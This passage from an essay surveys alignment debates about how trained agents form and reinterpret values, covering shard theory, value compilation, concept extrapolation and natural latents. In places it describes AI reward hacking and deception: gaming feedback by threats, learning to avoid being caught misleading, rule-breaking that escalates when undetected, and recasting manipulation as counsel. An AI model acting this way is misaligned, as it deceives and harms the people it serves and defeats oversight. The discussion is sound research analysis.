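Turner's main reply to Soares is the argument from foresight, that a strong diamond value would lead the agent to reject any plan that abandons diamonds. He says this assumes the diamond value is strong at the time of the final bargain among values. If that condition holds, Soares's opponents can grant his point about sensitivity and still expect a good result, but the argument about absent values gives a reason to doubt that it does.

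The reply also assumes that at least one value is about diamonds. In the discussion under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, John Wentworth points out that if every value is an imperfect proxy, some action will probably satisfy all of them while missing the real goal. For example, if an agent values glitter, a jeweller's cut and a diamond-like appearance, a warehouse of cut glass will satisfy all three.

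Turner finds a large number of values reassuring, because the more values are represented in a bargain, the more likely it is that one of them is what the trainers wanted. He would also rather be certain of getting a tenth of the reachable universe than have a 20% chance of getting all of it. So he and Soares are partly arguing about different goals. Soares wants to know how to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, while Turner wants an AI that makes a lot of diamonds among other things. If a diamond value survived with a modest share of the agent's resources, Turner would consider that a success, while Soares would consider it a failure.

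Turner also denies that values vanish for mysterious reasons. Soares had given the example of a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels a faint unease about it, and who may side with the unease after reflection. Turner replies that this can happen because the enjoyment conflicts directly with kindness and empathy, which are powerful and active when the person reflects, and because few other values support it. He still thinks a value's strength is some evidence that it will survive, since people are more likely to endorse things they often enjoy.

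By contrast, a value for making diamonds and a value for making staples conflict only over materials and energy. An agent with both could divide the supply, perhaps using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples, so it has no reason to eliminate either value. This distinction makes some losses predictable, but not the outcome of the commander's case. There the conflict is between a stronger and a weaker form of the same concern for life, and the concern could shrink to its weaker form without another value displacing it.

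Another commenter suggests treating reflection as a context like any other. If trainers get the AI to reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds, the diamond value should become active during reflection too. Ordinary training may already do some of this, because an AI that reflects on its tasks will sometimes receive rewards for the results. How far a value strengthened in mazes carries over to reflection is an empirical question.

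Turner's plan is to teach the diamond value before the AI understands its training, but an AI that can reflect on its values may already do so. Rewarding the AI for reaching the right conclusion might strengthen its concern for diamonds, or its skill at saying what trainers want to hear. Trainers would need a way to inspect its reasoning to tell the difference.

The commenters also considered human reproduction as a test. Evolution favored people who left descendants, but gave them separate desires, such as for sex and for their children's safety. If Soares is right about partial correlates, intelligent and powerful people might stop having children. One commenter noted that birth rates tend to be lower where education and income are higher, that contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and that the decline of religions that encouraged large families has contributed. Another replied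 that many people still want children for their own sake, including educated people in rich countries. The example fits a partial loss better than a complete one, but it is weak evidence about reflection because contraception can lower birth rates without anyone reconsidering their values.

### When local helping becomes global helping

Turner reverses the commander's problem with the example of a person who comes to care about people far away. That concern can come from the person's own habit of helping friends and neighbors or from social pressure.

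When someone who learned to help people nearby comes to care about strangers, whether this extends their old value or adds a new one depends on what they originally cared about. If they wanted people's needs to be met, and had only noticed the needs of people nearby, then the same value applies to the distant people they learn about. If they cared about those particular friends and neighbors, concern for strangers is a new value that the old one helped create. Turner says that he cares more about his own mother than about other people's mothers, and sees no need to apologize for it.

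The person's later approval can't settle the question, because they would approve either way. A better test is whether the person, with their earlier values and the same facts and arguments but no reward for agreeing, would have supported the change. This test is weaker if Soares is right about sensitivity, because the result might depend on the order in which the person hears the arguments.

When more situations come to trigger a value, the person can lose the particular attachments it started from. Suppose the person used to drive a sick neighbor to hospital and now gives to a distant charity. The new concern adds to the old one if they still drive the neighbor. But if they stop because donating an hour's wages would do more good abroad, the new concern has in practice replaced the old one, even if empathy and fairness led them there. Psychologists have used donation experiments to study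 how concern varies between near and distant recipients, but these experiments would miss this loss if they recorded only the gift.

### Values that stay tied to their contexts

Soares and Turner both expect reflection to remove most conflicts between an agent's values in different contexts. A 2026 essay defends a milder form of fragmentation, in which an intelligent agent's values stay context-bound and never combine into one utility function. Such an agent would have no single goal to lose, however capable it became, but it might abandon a long plan halfway through because the plan had changed its circumstances.

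The essay begins with a counting argument. Suppose there are n states of the world, k contexts and m possible scores for each state. There are mⁿ utility functions that ignore context and mⁿᵏ that may depend on it. The share that ignores context is therefore

mⁿ / mⁿᵏ = 1 / mⁿ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.

With three states, two contexts and ten possible scores, 1,000 of the million possible value functions, or one in a thousand, ignore context. With four contexts, it is one in a billion. A real agent has an enormous number of contexts, because its context includes what it observes, what it remembers and the condition of its hardware. The essay infers that an untrained agent almost certainly has context-dependent values and that training is unlikely to remove the dependence everywhere.

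The count treats a function as context-dependent if its score changes even slightly between contexts, even when the change hardly affects behavior. But context-independent functions remain rare under a looser standard. In the example with four contexts, if we allow each score to differ by one step from its value in the first context, their share rises only to about one in 80,000.

The more serious problem is that the count treats every score as an independent random draw, which isn't how training produces them. For example, a network that has learned to tell cats from other things might be shown 20 new pictures. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. If the network chose at random among the labellings that fit its training pictures, it would get about half the new ones wrong. Real networks do much better because they apply the same learned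 features to old and new pictures.

A network that evaluates outcomes can reuse features in the same way. If one "diamond" feature affects the network's decisions in every context, the scores it gives in different contexts will rise and fall together, and making them differ would require additional learning. So the large number of possible context-dependent functions is little evidence of how often training produces one. Shard theory gives a better reason to expect context-dependence, which is that rewards strengthen computations in the situations where those computations were active.

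Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found some evidence of consistency in trained models. In *Utility Engineering*, they sampled large language models' preferences independently and found that they were highly consistent with one another, more so in larger models. Random scores would not produce this pattern, but a model with consistent stated preferences could still act on different values in different situations. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the count based on random scores than against the essay's conclusion.

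The essay also argues that rewarding success doesn't favor a single lasting goal. Two agents could learn to travel from A to D through B and C, one wanting to reach D throughout, and the other wanting B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. They behave identically, so they earn the same reward. This is correct for a fixed route, but if the trainers sometimes block the path from B to C, the agent that wants D can look for a detour, while the other needs a further want for each new situation. Varied training therefore favors the lasting goal, but only within the range of situations it covers.

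Even if training produces context-bound values, they might not survive reflection, since an agent whose values conflict has a reason to reconcile them, as in the bargain that ends Turner's story. The essay's reply is that an agent might regard the way its wants change with context as part of its identity, and try to preserve that pattern instead of whatever it wants at the moment. This is possible, but an agent that wants to preserve the pattern already has one preference that holds across contexts.

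In a related discussion, one commenter claimed that agents don't generally preserve utility functions that depend on time or context, and another objected that they do. The answer depends on whether time is part of what the agent wants or changes what it wants. An agent that always wants to have tea on Mondays and coffee on Tuesdays has a stable preference and will protect it. But if it wants tea for the rest of its life on Monday, then coffee for the rest of its life on Tuesday, it has a reason each day to prevent the next day's change of mind.

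Turner's account leaves some room for values that never unify. He thinks an agent has the most to gain from consistency in the situations it expects to meet, and wouldn't spend much computation on a policy for strange situations it doesn't expect. The agent would reconcile values that often interfere with one another, but it might leave a value that seldom interacts with the others as training left it. A later ontology shift could bring such a value into conflict with the rest for the first time, in a situation the earlier reconciliation didn't cover.

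## The view that the agent's favoured concept decides what the value means

Turner and Soares disagree about how an agent reconciles its values, but both write as if the agent already knew what each value was about, and often it doesn't. A habit of reaching for a juice pouch consists of a trigger and a movement, and neither specifies whether the point was juice, sweetness or relief from thirst. Before the agent can protect or trade off such a value, it has to decide what the value is about, and it can only do so with the concepts it has at the time. If those concepts have changed since it learned the value, the new ones may determine what it decides.

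Thane Ruthenis reaches this view by asking how a planner would turn habits into goals, and Steven Byrnes by distinguishing how an agent learns facts from how it learns desires. John Wentworth raises a different possibility, that a value had an unintended target all along and a change in the world model merely reveals it.

### Turning habits into goals

The agent in Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) starts with a world model and many heuristics, simple rules for action much like early shards. It has no record of why these rules led to reward. Later it acquires a planner, a general problem-solver that takes a description of a desired state and looks for actions that would bring it about.

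The heuristics don't supply such descriptions. Some are bare if-then patterns, like shutting one's eyes against a bright light. Others do aim at something, but only within one part of the world model, as a skill at chess concerns only the board. The planner therefore has to work out goals from the way the heuristics behave, a process Ruthenis calls *value compilation*. It goes roughly like this:

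1. The planner observes when a heuristic becomes active, and also runs it on imagined situations to see what it would recommend.
2. It looks for something in the world model that the heuristic reliably keeps near a certain level, and treats this as the heuristic's goal.
3. If two goals together keep some further thing steady, the planner adopts that further thing as the goal and stops caring about the original two for their own sake.
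4. If it finds nothing that connects two goals, it keeps both and weighs them by strength when they conflict.

Ruthenis illustrates the third step with a vain man who grew up rich and came to like expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult he concludes that what he really values is high status. He would now happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. The same step can reverse a decision. Someone who has always recoiled from murder may conclude that what she dislikes is people dying, and may then be willing to kill a serial killer.

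The planner can choose only among things its world model represents. If the vain man had never formed a concept of status, he might have decided that he valued comfort or good workmanship, and either would have fitted his childhood habits about as well as status did. A stone-gatherer that had spent its time among dealers instead of learning chemistry might explain its habits as a search for stones that sell.

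Ruthenis accepts that several compiled sets of values can be consistent with the same heuristics. He thinks this is probably fine for people, because any of those sets would represent their desires fairly. He is more worried about AI, where perhaps only some of them would leave humanity alive.

### The spider example

The order in which an agent compiles its values can also matter. Ruthenis imagines a person with three equally strong tendencies: they like looking at spiders, like learning about spider biology, and want to flee when a spider is physically near. They live in a country with few spiders but have an internet connection, so they spend their days looking at pictures of spiders and reading facts about them, and rarely feel the urge to flee. They compile the first two tendencies into a single value, "I like spiders".

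Then they move to a country full of spiders and discover that they are afraid of them. They might revise the value to "I like spiders, but only from a distance", or they might suppress the fear because it conflicts with their liking whenever it becomes active. If they had grown up around plenty of spiders, all three tendencies would have had the same chance to shape the result, and they might have concluded that spiders are quite interesting but frightening.

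Ruthenis suggests that a compiled goal has about the combined strength of the tendencies it came from. If each tendency has a strength of 1, liking spiders has a strength of 2 and can outweigh the fear. But this sum doesn't explain why the order matters, since the two original tendencies also add up to 2. The order matters because it changes where the values apply. Enjoying pictures was active at the computer and had little influence when a spider was climbing up the person's arm. "I like spiders" applies there too, because it is about spiders in general. The person's choice of concept extended the value to a situation that their experience had never covered.

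An agent that regrets compiling earlier goals into a value may be able to undo it. In one of Ruthenis's cases, a desire to smoke conflicts with a concern for health. If the smoker works out that the desire came from wanting to relax and to feel cool, they can satisfy both of those wants with a stylish fidget toy. Tracing a value back to earlier goals could also help an agent whose concept turns out to refer to nothing, provided those goals still make sense.

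People may find it hard to recover those earlier goals. Once someone acts on a compiled value for long enough, it becomes a habit itself and is reinforced by the rewards that would have maintained the older habits, which then fade. A network that no longer updates its weights keeps all its original heuristics, so Ruthenis thinks it might correct its early mistakes and reach a result that doesn't depend on the order. The result would still depend on the network's concepts, because each new attempt would use whatever the world model contained at the time.

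A commenter on the essay objected that heuristics reflect facts about which actions once led to reward, but are not statements of those facts. Similarly, a worn path reflects where people have walked, but is not a recommendation to go there. If so, a planner that asks what a heuristic is for has no answer to recover and must make one up. This strengthens the case for reinterpretation, but makes it less clear what Ruthenis could mean by a correct compilation.

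The commenter also saw no reason why the heuristics should lose control to the planner. Ruthenis argues that they would because an agent pulled in different directions defeats its own plans, consulting a long list of habits is slow, and compiled goals work better in strange surroundings. In an alien society, someone who knows only the norms of a small human culture would be at a loss, but someone who wants to satisfy others' preferences would still have something to aim for. These reasons don't apply equally to every value. An agent can like salty food for years without deciding what that liking is about. The essay *Value systematization* points out that people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food, and suggests that AIs may systematize their values much less than people do.

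### Learning facts and learning desires

Byrnes studies the safety of a hypothetical AI that would learn much as he thinks the brain does. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) distinguishes two lifelong learning processes in people. One updates the world model from the senses, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates desires from reward, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. It can also remove desires, as when someone becomes depressed, finds things they used to enjoy unpleasant and stops wanting to do them.

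If the second process keeps running, an AI's desires match the reward more and more closely, including the mistakes in it. For example, if people's feedback is part of the reward, the AI could get good feedback by kidnapping their families. Byrnes calls this *specification gaming*, the exploitation of errors and edge cases in a reward.

A simple version of the second process shows how this could happen. The AI keeps an estimate V of how rewarding each kind of action is, and after receiving a reward r it replaces V with

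V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 four times out of five, so its V settles at about 0.8, while threats always earn a reward of 1 but start with a V of 0. If α is 0.1, the V for threats is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n attempts, which first exceeds 0.8 on the sixteenth. If the designers set α to 0 before the AI has tried any threats, honest work keeps its lead.

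Stopping the updates creates a different problem. The AI still has to learn how the world works if it is to do anything important, so it encounters options that its fixed desires never covered and has to extrapolate those desires to concepts that didn't exist when they formed. Byrnes therefore sees a trade-off between this extrapolation and letting the desires keep updating, which makes them drift towards exploiting the reward. He offers no solution, though he thinks that stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude and that designers would do better to prevent only certain updates in certain situations.

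### Extrapolating a concept

Byrnes considers two dangers of stopping too soon. The minor one is path dependence: if an AI fixes its own desires early, its final goals may depend even on the random numbers used to start its training. The major one is *concept extrapolation*, the need to decide how a fuzzy concept applies to new cases. A concept like human flourishing is a bundle of associations that shift as the AI learns and thinks, so someone who makes the concept desirable and then lets the AI go on learning cannot rely on it to keep wanting the same thing.

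Suppose designers have made an AI want to be corrigible, which roughly means helpful to its supervisors and open to correction by them. It considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some of what corrigibility suggests and clash with other parts, and the AI's training never made it choose between them. New technology could produce much stranger cases.

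A person facing such a case would keep thinking about it from different angles, and would have innate social reactions to each possibility. Byrnes isn't sure what an AI without those reactions would do. It might form a preference almost at random, in which case the value's meaning would depend on some accident of the AI's concepts. It might dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might replace its old concept with new ones that it has no feelings about, and so become indifferent to what it once wanted. This last failure is the same as that of Dai's coin-collecting robot, except that the AI doesn't crash.

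Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because the concept of "flourishing" misleadingly seems to extend perfectly to new cases. To a human, "flourishing" is largely another word for "good", so when people ask whether an unfamiliar way of life is flourishing, they mostly consult their own sense of whether it is good. The AI has learned associations with the word, but it doesn't have the human reactions that produce new judgments.

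A commenter was less sure of this difference, because models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral situations, using intuitions that must come from somewhere. Byrnes had already answered part of this objection in the essay, where he argues that science-fiction scenarios aren't really new to a language model because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. In his reply, he added that he thinks current language models are basically fine because they learned by imitating people, but that he expects reward to influence later systems more. He also conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion wrongly.

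Another response is to give the AI a concept precise enough to stay unambiguous whatever the AI learns. Byrnes doesn't consider this hopeless, but he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and also help protect society from other dangerous AIs. He expects failures of extrapolation to be blatant, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

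### When manipulation becomes counsel

In a later essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes examines a value that better understanding might undermine. Most people think it is good to counsel someone and bad to manipulate them. He argues that they draw this distinction by treating a person's free will as uncaused. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and conclude that Bob manipulated Ahmed.

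An AI that could predict people very well would see that even their deepest desires have causes, and that it could influence many of those causes. It could foresee how almost any conversation would change what people want, and its old concept of manipulation would do little to help it decide which changes to avoid. If the AI also had a goal that such influence could serve, it would have a reason to classify its influence as counsel, and its value against manipulation would remain but no longer prevent anything. Byrnes notes that people who become good at influencing others also tend to classify their influence this way, which is why there are books called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

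If a mind can keep many ontologies, as Pope holds, the AI might retain the everyday picture of free will alongside its more accurate one. Byrnes discusses a similar case. When he walks at night the moon seems to follow him, which implies that his visual world model puts it at the wrong distance. He could still plan lunar trajectories at NASA, because he would use physics and ignore how the moon looks. Keeping both models would do little to protect the AI's objection to manipulation. The AI would plan its dealings with people using the accurate model, while the objection remained in the everyday model that it wasn't using. Keeping an old ontology preserves a value only if the agent consults that ontology when making the decisions the value is supposed to affect.

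### Compassion for aliens

People do apply some of their values to cases far outside their experience, and Byrnes describes how this might work. In his example, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, an alien he could never meet will get an annoying speck of dust in its eye, but 100,000 people will be protected from HIV. No one will ever know, and he presses it. Omega comes back every day with a worse deal. By the tenth day, the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and he refuses to press it.

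Byrnes compares this with a laboratory AI that sometimes breaks a rule without getting caught. Breaking the rule leads to reward, so training strengthens the tendency, and the AI moves on to more serious violations. He asks why people in his position wouldn't learn to accept worse and worse deals in the same way.

Part of his answer is that a person's reward depends on what they are thinking. Imagining the aliens suffering is unpleasant for him, so pressing the button would lower his reward even if nobody found out. The AI's reward depends only on its behavior and the state of the world outside it, so it loses nothing unless someone catches it.

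Thoughts about these aliens trigger compassion even though the aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain has innate detectors for human faces, voices and touch, which together indicate that another person is present. When they do, a second detector learns what else is going on in the mind, and so comes to recognize the idea of someone suffering. When nobody is present, the second detector stops learning but keeps operating. It can therefore respond to the thought of an alien, and the alien's absence doesn't train it to ignore the suffering.

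On this account, people avoid Byrnes's trade-off by updating part of what they care about only in the right situations. This helps preserve a desire, but it doesn't ensure that the desire is good. Byrnes suggests that something similar maintains phobias. If the very idea of a spider causes fear, nothing in the brain establishes that harmless garden spiders don't warrant fear, and the phobia can survive thousands of encounters.

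On this account, compassion also depends heavily on the world model. Byrnes feels compassion for the aliens because he thinks of them as beings who suffer. If he came to think of them as elaborate machinery, the same detector might not respond, even though what he learned from the people around him had not changed. A change of concepts could therefore narrow compassion as well as widen it.

A commenter pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer every day, yet few objected to slavery. Byrnes replied that indifference needs no special explanation, because people are indifferent to most things, such as whether a tree has an odd number of leaves. He was puzzled that compassion for distant beings exists at all. His reply is fair, but the commenter's example suggests that the physical presence of others isn't enough to make people feel compassion for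 them. How people classify them may matter just as much.

### The wrong concept from the start

An agent may seem to change its values when it has only learned enough to act on the values it already had. Wentworth argued in the discussion under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* that this could happen to Turner's robot. The trainers reward it for approaching diamonds, but they will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose they consistently mistake a certain kind of clear glass for diamond. A value for diamonds doesn't fit the rewards they give for glass, but a value for whatever they label as diamond fits every reward. Once the network can represent the labelling process, training should strengthen that value more than the value for diamonds.

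Pope doubted that a network would discover the labelling process. People, even neuroscientists who know about their own reward circuitry, don't usually end up pursuing its activity. They had to learn from research that it existed, because it is very hard to infer a distant cause from its effects. Pope also noted that networks often memorize exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding the more complicated rule that explains them.

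Wentworth partly accepted this but thought that the AI only needed to find a simple pattern in the mistakes. He gave the example of an AI trained on human feedback that learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to its human judges to be grasping the ball. The AI didn't need to understand the judges to do this.

Turner replied that the robot already has a concept of a diamond when the rewards begin, but has never seen the trainers' labelling, so the diamond concept should be easier to use. Wentworth answered that neither value corresponds to a single concept. To approach a diamond, the robot has to combine "diamond" with ideas of approaching and of its own body, and a regular labelling mistake might take no more concepts than that to express. Byrnes similarly doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading". He expects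 an AI to learn the second first, because people react as soon as they notice that someone has misled them.

Pope also argued that the mistaken value would be only one of many overlapping versions of the diamond value the network would form. Wentworth argued that this might not help, because conditions that make one imperfect version fail probably make others fail in similar ways. Versions that fail together could then control the robot's behavior if they had enough of the total weight.

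The weight of such a group would depend on how training divides influence among values. Suppose the robot encounters 100 objects and the trainers mislabel five in a predictable way. A value that follows the labels matches all 100 rewards, and a value for diamonds matches 95. Wentworth expected weight to grow exponentially with the number of correct matches. If each match doubles a value's weight, the labelling value ends up 32 (2⁵) times as heavy as the diamond value, which has about 3% of the total. If weight grows in proportion to the number of matches, the diamond value has 95/195 of the total, or about 49%.

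For mistakes within one kind of situation, Turner's guess was closer to the second case. Neither he nor Wentworth cited measurements. Wentworth later said his concern didn't depend on the exponential rule, because long training on varied data could also favor the version that fits the mistakes.

If Wentworth is right, the problem starts before the ontology shift. A robot that continues to collect glass after learning to tell it from diamonds is extending a value that was wrong from the start, though it may seem to have reinterpreted that value. Trainers could prevent this problem with better labels, but even perfect labels wouldn't determine how a robot later redefines a concept that fits all of them.

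### Why a value might have to be reinterpreted

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) that a value must be open to new ideas to last. To value something, an agent must be able to refer to it, which means being able to find it and learn more about it as it really is. Someone who likes blueberries, for example, relies on their eyes to recognize them, their hands to pick them and their memory of where they grow. A label that couldn't be updated with new information about blueberries would soon stop referring to them.

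Benson-Tilsen's main example is the wish to be governed by a parliament. People who want this want parliament to decide on laws and budgets, though they needn't have any particular ones in mind. They also want it to decide questions that nobody has thought of yet, so their value can apply to new situations through debate and negotiation. But if parliament can't understand a powerful new technology, people who do understand it can use it to take power. A new way of thinking would be even harder to deal with, because parliament would have to understand it even to ban it.

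The same could happen within a mind. If a value for diamonds can't work with a new set of concepts, other values will guide the agent's plans through those concepts, and nothing about those values would preserve the diamond value's influence. This selection argument gives a reason to expect that the values still influencing an agent after many discoveries will be ones the agent has restated in new terms. It doesn't show that those values will still concern what they did at first.

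In another of Benson-Tilsen's examples, someone concludes that God gave them a voice so that they could sing. They have interpreted something they already had, and a voice can be used to sing, but the result is a new value because until then the voice had been for speaking. The parliament example is also a favorable case, because a parliament has members who can apply its procedures to new questions. A value for diamonds has no such procedure and depends on the rest of the agent, including the parts with other goals, to interpret it.

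### Is there a difference from correct extension?

The vain man might object that learning about status didn't change what he wanted, but helped him understand it. As with the stone-gatherer, we can ask in principle what he would have concluded from the same history if he had later learned about something else, such as craftsmanship. Researchers can do something similar with trained models by changing how they describe the same training examples and checking whether the models generalize differently. But if the man would have chosen fine furniture over yachts, this shows only that the concept affected the result, not which result was right or that either was wrong.

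Neither the agent's past behavior nor later approval can decide what the value means. In the essay on manipulation, Byrnes observes that brainwashed people would by definition be very happy about it afterwards. He also considers comparing a person's conclusions with those they would reach on their own, in good conditions and with unlimited time. But he isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, or that a person could reflect for that long without going mad.

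The trainers of an AI can compare what it does with what they intended, a standard the vain man lacks. If they wanted diamonds, an AI that collects glass has the wrong value, however it acquired that value. This comparison works as long as the trainers' own concept covers the case. When a discovery splits a concept they share with the AI, they may never have formed an intention about either half, and they have to interpret their own value before they can judge the AI's interpretation.

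The same difficulty arises in human moral change, where there are no trainers. The commenter who defended language models against Byrnes remarked that today's morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian, since we have given up worshipping Ra. We may believe that the Egyptian would agree with us after enough reflection, but we would believe that whether or not it was true. A rule for translating utilities from old concepts to new ones could settle the question only if there were a reason to choose that rule that didn't depend on the concepts we now favor.

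## Whether the valued concept survives in the new world model

An agent needs a rule for translating its values only when the old concept has no clear counterpart in the new world model. Often there is a clear counterpart. Someone who learns that people consist of cells doesn't have to work out what friendship now means, because the new model still contains friends.

In a discussion of value systematization, one commenter generalized this, arguing that an agent will never want to change a value if the value conflicts with none of its other values and its model of what it values is right at the level of abstraction the value refers to. For example, you can love a friend and understand their personality well while knowing nothing about their brain cells or how their job affects society. Learning about either would not change your love unless you also cared about cells or society. The commenter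 admitted that the case is contrived, since most people do care about society and would think less of a friend whose job turned out to harm others.

The claim also distinguishes changes of value from corrections of fact. If you are about to send money to a friend and notice that you have a stranger's account number, you will switch to the right number. Your plan has changed, but you still want to send your friend the money.

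The other participant in the exchange offered a harder case. An owner cares about a particular gear, which happens to drive a piston. The gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms, so there is no clear line between this gear and a different one. It would be simpler to care about whichever gear drives the piston, and the owner may come to do so and then not mind swapping the gear for a copy. The first commenter replied that an owner who does this has learned something about what they valued all along. Whether or not that is right, the gear doesn't meet the claim's condition. The owner's model treated the gear as a single lasting object, and that concept turned out to be vague at the level the value refers to.

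The commenter set ontology shifts aside by considering an agent with a perfect world model. For an agent that is still learning, the claim helps only if we know when a level of description will survive a change in the model.

### A theorem about shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that partly answers this question. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. We can also think of Alice and Bob as one agent before and after an ontology shift. Each model makes predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and explains them with hidden variables of its own, called latents. The theorem has three conditions:

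1. **Agreement.** Both models give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
2. **Mediation.** Bob's latent, M, explains all the dependence between the two parts. Once you know M, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
3. **Redundancy.** Alice's concept, R, is a function of either part alone, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If all three hold, M determines R, so anyone who knows the state of Bob's latent can work out the state of Alice's concept, however strange the rest of Bob's model is.

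When the conditions hold exactly, the two parts X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M. A variable that is independent of itself can take only one value, so R can't vary once M is fixed.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. If two agents each use a natural latent over the same parts, the two latents determine each other, so the agents have the same concept under different names.

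Conversely, if Alice can be sure of finding her concept in Bob's model whatever latent he uses, the concept must satisfy the redundancy condition. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's concept must therefore be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must also be a function of X₂. Wentworth and Lorell also require Alice's latent to mediate, since otherwise a concept that never varied would qualify. They show that, among latents that mediate, the natural ones are exactly those Alice can be sure of finding in Bob's model.

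A valued concept can survive without being a natural latent. You can tell from either half of a stone whether it is a diamond, so the concept is redundant across the halves. It doesn't mediate between them, because they also share a tint that being a diamond doesn't explain. But any new model that explains everything the halves have in common must determine whether the stone is a diamond.

### Gas and coin flips

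Few concepts satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for error. The errors are in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for something certain and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that mediation fails by ε₁ bits, and that each part alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R. Then M leaves at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂

bits of uncertainty about R.

The temperature of a gas comes close to being a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Either region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Once you know the temperature, the details of one region give almost no further information about the other, because many collisions have scrambled those details.

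Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler case. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once you know it. The concept R is the median of the first batch, so the first batch determines it exactly, while the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about R. Counting the errors of the two batches separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit of uncertainty without knowing the bias.

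Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the two medians are likely to differ only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the median is then almost equally likely to take either value. A concept that divides a continuous quantity in two can therefore translate very well overall but badly near the dividing line.

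### A warm room and a sincere friend

Suppose an agent values keeping a room warm, and the air is mixed well enough that either half of the room reveals the temperature. The agent then learns that heat is the motion of molecules, and its new model describes only molecules. If the new model makes the same predictions about the air and explains why the two halves resemble each other, it still determines the temperature, so the agent's value still refers to something. The people in Arbital's example, who picture moving particles and conclude that nothing was ever warm, still have the information they need to apply their value but have stopped connecting it to that value.

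Suppose an agent values having friends who really like it. Let X₁ be how a companion behaves on Monday and X₂ how the companion behaves on Friday. Some companions are cold and the rest are friendly, but half of the friendly ones are flatterers who behave exactly as real friends do. The agent's old model has all three kinds of companion. Its new model has only cold and friendly ones, which leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether a friendly companion is sincere. Both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and explain the dependence between them, so the agent could lose the distinction it cares about most without predicting either day's behavior any worse.

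The new model must represent sincerity only if sincerity shows in at least two places, because the model then has to explain why they match. If only the companion's private diary shows whether they are sincere, the model can treat this as a detail of the diary. But if real friends also help in emergencies and flatterers don't, the model must again distinguish the two to explain why the diary predicts who helps.

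In the discussion that followed the paper, one commenter pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine. Whether a painting is the original is one example, if the copy is good enough. Values like these depend on distinctions that help little with prediction, so an agent trying to predict better has little reason to keep those distinctions.

### What the theorem leaves out

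The agreement condition fails when learning changes an agent's predictions, as it usually does. After the stone-gatherer learns about cut glass, for example, it expects different things of a glittering stone. The condition applies only to the two parts in question, so a discovery about distant galaxies can leave the warm room unaffected. Even so, the theorem applies much better to agents that redescribe what they already predicted than to agents that discover something about it.

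A commenter suggested that if an advanced AI predicts some part of the world only slightly better than people do, an approximate version of the theorem would guarantee that people's concepts for that part have counterparts in the AI's model. But the theorem's tolerance for error doesn't always extend to the requirement that the two agents' predictions agree. Suppose Alice is certain that two archives hold the same random file of 10,000 bits, while Bob allows one chance in 1,000 that they hold unrelated files. By the measure that Wentworth and Lorell use for errors, their predictions differ by only about 0.0014 bits. Bob's latent might be the shared file if there is one, and otherwise just the fact that there isn't. In one case out of 1,000, that latent leaves 10,000 bits of uncertainty about what Alice would read in the first archive, which averages to 10 bits over all cases.

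A failure this rare may not matter to someone who only observes the archives, but it could matter to an agent whose plans can make rare situations common. An AI that reshapes its surroundings may spend most of its time in situations that had almost no probability under the old model.

Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only if each part alone determines some common quantity and the parts are independent once you know it. The heights of two sisters are correlated through shared genes and upbringing, but you can't determine those causes from either height alone. Different models could explain the correlation in different ways, and the concept of a tall family may not appear in all of them.

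Finally, the theorem shows that someone could calculate the old concept from the new latent, but not that the agent performs the calculation or that the value uses the result. Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners, and a trained network needn't resemble them. How often networks share concepts, and how long they keep them, are empirical questions.

### What different networks have in common

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on one representation of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. They compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each item, they measured the overlap between its ten nearest neighbors in the image model and its ten nearest in the language model. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable, as did some other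 measures of similarity. Later tests support a narrower claim than the original hypothesis.

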